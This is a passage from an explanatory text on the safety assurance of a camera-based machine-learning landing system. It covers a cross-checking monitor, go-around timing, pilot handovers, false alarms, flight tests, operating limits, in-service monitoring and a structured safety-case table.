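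In the landing system, the monitor could compare the camera's sideways position with one from satellite navigation, and trip if they differ by more than five metres for two seconds. The earlier drift starts at a height of 150 metres and grows by half a metre per second. The gap reaches five metres after ten seconds and the monitor trips after twelve, when the aircraft is six metres off the centreline and 108 metres up. If the satellite position is wrong by three metres in the same direction, the monitor trips after 18 seconds, when the aircraft is nine metres off and 87 metres up. Either is much better than being 15 metres off at a height of 45 metres. A lower threshold would catch the drift sooner, but ordinary satellite errors would trip the monitor more often.

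The backup also has to start early enough to work. With the earlier figures, a go-around must begin by a height of 25 metres. The aircraft descends seven metres during the two-second wait to confirm the error, so an automatic go-around protects it only if the gap passes the threshold while the aircraft is above 32 metres. If the monitor only alerts a pilot who takes four seconds to respond, that height rises to 46 metres.

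An automatic switch saves those four seconds but creates a handover the pilot did not request. The nose rises and the engines speed up while the pilot expects to land. A pilot who sees the runway straight ahead may push the nose down, as the first officer did at Nagoya. The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns control as soon as the two positions agree, control could alternate between the function and the backup as the error fluctuates, much as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Keeping the backup engaged until the pilot selects something else avoids this cycle, provided the pilot knows which system is flying.

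Trials should therefore include a justified switch, a false one, and one that comes while the pilot is already correcting the error. Testers should record whether the aircraft stays within its limits and whether pilots can say, five seconds after each switch, which system is in control. The gradual blending of commands that Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A avoids a sudden jump but leaves the pilot with only partial control, which calls for a different test.

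False switches can cancel out the monitor's benefit. Suppose a fleet makes a million approaches, with 10 real drifts and 1,000 false switches. If pilots alone would have missed a tenth of the drifts, a monitor that catches every drift prevents one accident. If one false switch in 10,000 leads to an accident because a surprised pilot mishandles the go-around, the monitor also causes 0.1 accidents, so it is clearly worthwhile. But if pilots would have missed only 1% of the drifts, it prevents 0.1 accidents and causes 0.1. Whether to install it therefore depends on how often pilots miss drifts and how often they mishandle false switches, and simulator trials are the only practical way to measure either rate.

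### Flight tests, limits on use and training

Flight tests are best for checking the claims the simulation depends on. Engineers can fly ordinary approaches in the conditions they simulated and compare the network's errors, the aircraft's response and the monitor's behaviour with the predictions. They can also practise dangerous handovers at a safe height by treating, say, 1,000 metres as the ground, so that the pilot feels real acceleration and hears real engines. But the camera has no runway in view, so engineers have to feed in a false position, and these handover tests can't be used to assess the network.

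Limits on use keep the function out of conditions where it is known to be weak. In the earlier example where most silent drifts happen in low sun, crews miss 362 drifts out of 1,000, all but 2 of them in low sun. Banning use of the system in low sun would leave only those 2. If crews ignore the ban on one low-sun approach in 20, they miss another 18, for a total of 20. The limit still cuts the risk by a factor of 18, but most of the remaining risk comes from the few crews who break it. The system could enforce this limit itself, since it can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and runway heading.

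Training is the weakest of these supports for silent failures, because it cannot replace a cue that is missing from the cockpit. It can teach pilots when to check the guidance against the view outside and what the backup does after the system switches to it. Airlines then have to provide the same training that the trial pilots received, and repeat it before pilots forget it. Developers could find out how soon pilots forget by testing some of the trial pilots on the backup's behaviour six months later.

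### Monitoring in service

In-service monitoring tests the assumptions that developers could not settle beforehand. EASA asks regulators to consider how operators will detect declining performance, changes in input data, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. According to CAPA's note, continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detector once it was in use.

For the landing system, an operator could record each position estimated from the camera alongside the satellite position, as well as every alert, disconnection and go-around. If the safety assessment is based on one silent drift per 100,000 approaches and the fleet flies that many in a year, the operator should expect about one a year. If that rate is correct, four or more would occur in only about 2% of years, so four would be a good reason to restrict the system while engineers investigate. Small errors that correct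 themselves are more frequent and can give an earlier warning.

Developers can also use the records to correct the pilot model. If simulator trials predicted that 2% of pilots would take more than six seconds to respond to an alert, 500 alerts in service should produce about ten slow responses. Forty slow responses would mean that pilots are slower than the trials suggested. Pilots' associations would need assurances that airlines will use such data to improve the design and not to punish individuals, since pilots who fear punishment may switch the system off.

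When the satellite and camera positions are wrong in the same way, the operator records an ordinary approach, so these records miss the error. Monitoring also cannot justify releasing a function whose risk is still unknown.

### A structured safety argument

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, starts from a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For the landing system, the top claim might be that uncaught silent drifts occur less than once in ten million flight hours within the permitted conditions. That claim would depend on all the claims in the table.

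| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The network drifts silently no more than once in 100,000 hours | Learning assurance and component tests on unfamiliar runways | Conditions missing from the test data |
| Simulated errors resemble real ones | Flight tests and paired real and rendered pictures | A good match only in fine weather |
| The monitor catches nine drifts in ten, in time | Fast-time simulation with inserted errors, checked in flight | Satellite errors that coincide with camera errors |
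| Crews miss fewer than one in ten of the rest | Human-in-the-loop trials with unprepared airline crews | Trials that used easier drifts than the monitor lets through |
| Crews handle false switches safely | Simulator trials, and handovers flown at a safe height | Practised or forewarned pilots |
| Airlines use the system only within its limits | Automatic checks, procedures and training | Crews who have broken a limit without consequence |
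| These figures remain true | Monitoring in service and tests of each new version | Errors that the recorded data cannot reveal |

Simulation contributes to most rows of the table but is not enough on its own for any of them. Some of the numbers also depend on one another. One drift in 100,000 hours, with nine in ten caught by the monitor and more than nine in ten of the rest caught by the crew, just meets the target of one uncaught drift in ten million hours. But if the monitor lets through mainly slow drifts and crews miss 40% of those, the rate is one in 2.5 million hours, four times the target. The developer would then have to lower the monitor's threshold and accept more false switches, or change the display so that slow drifts are easier to see, and test the new design with new crews.
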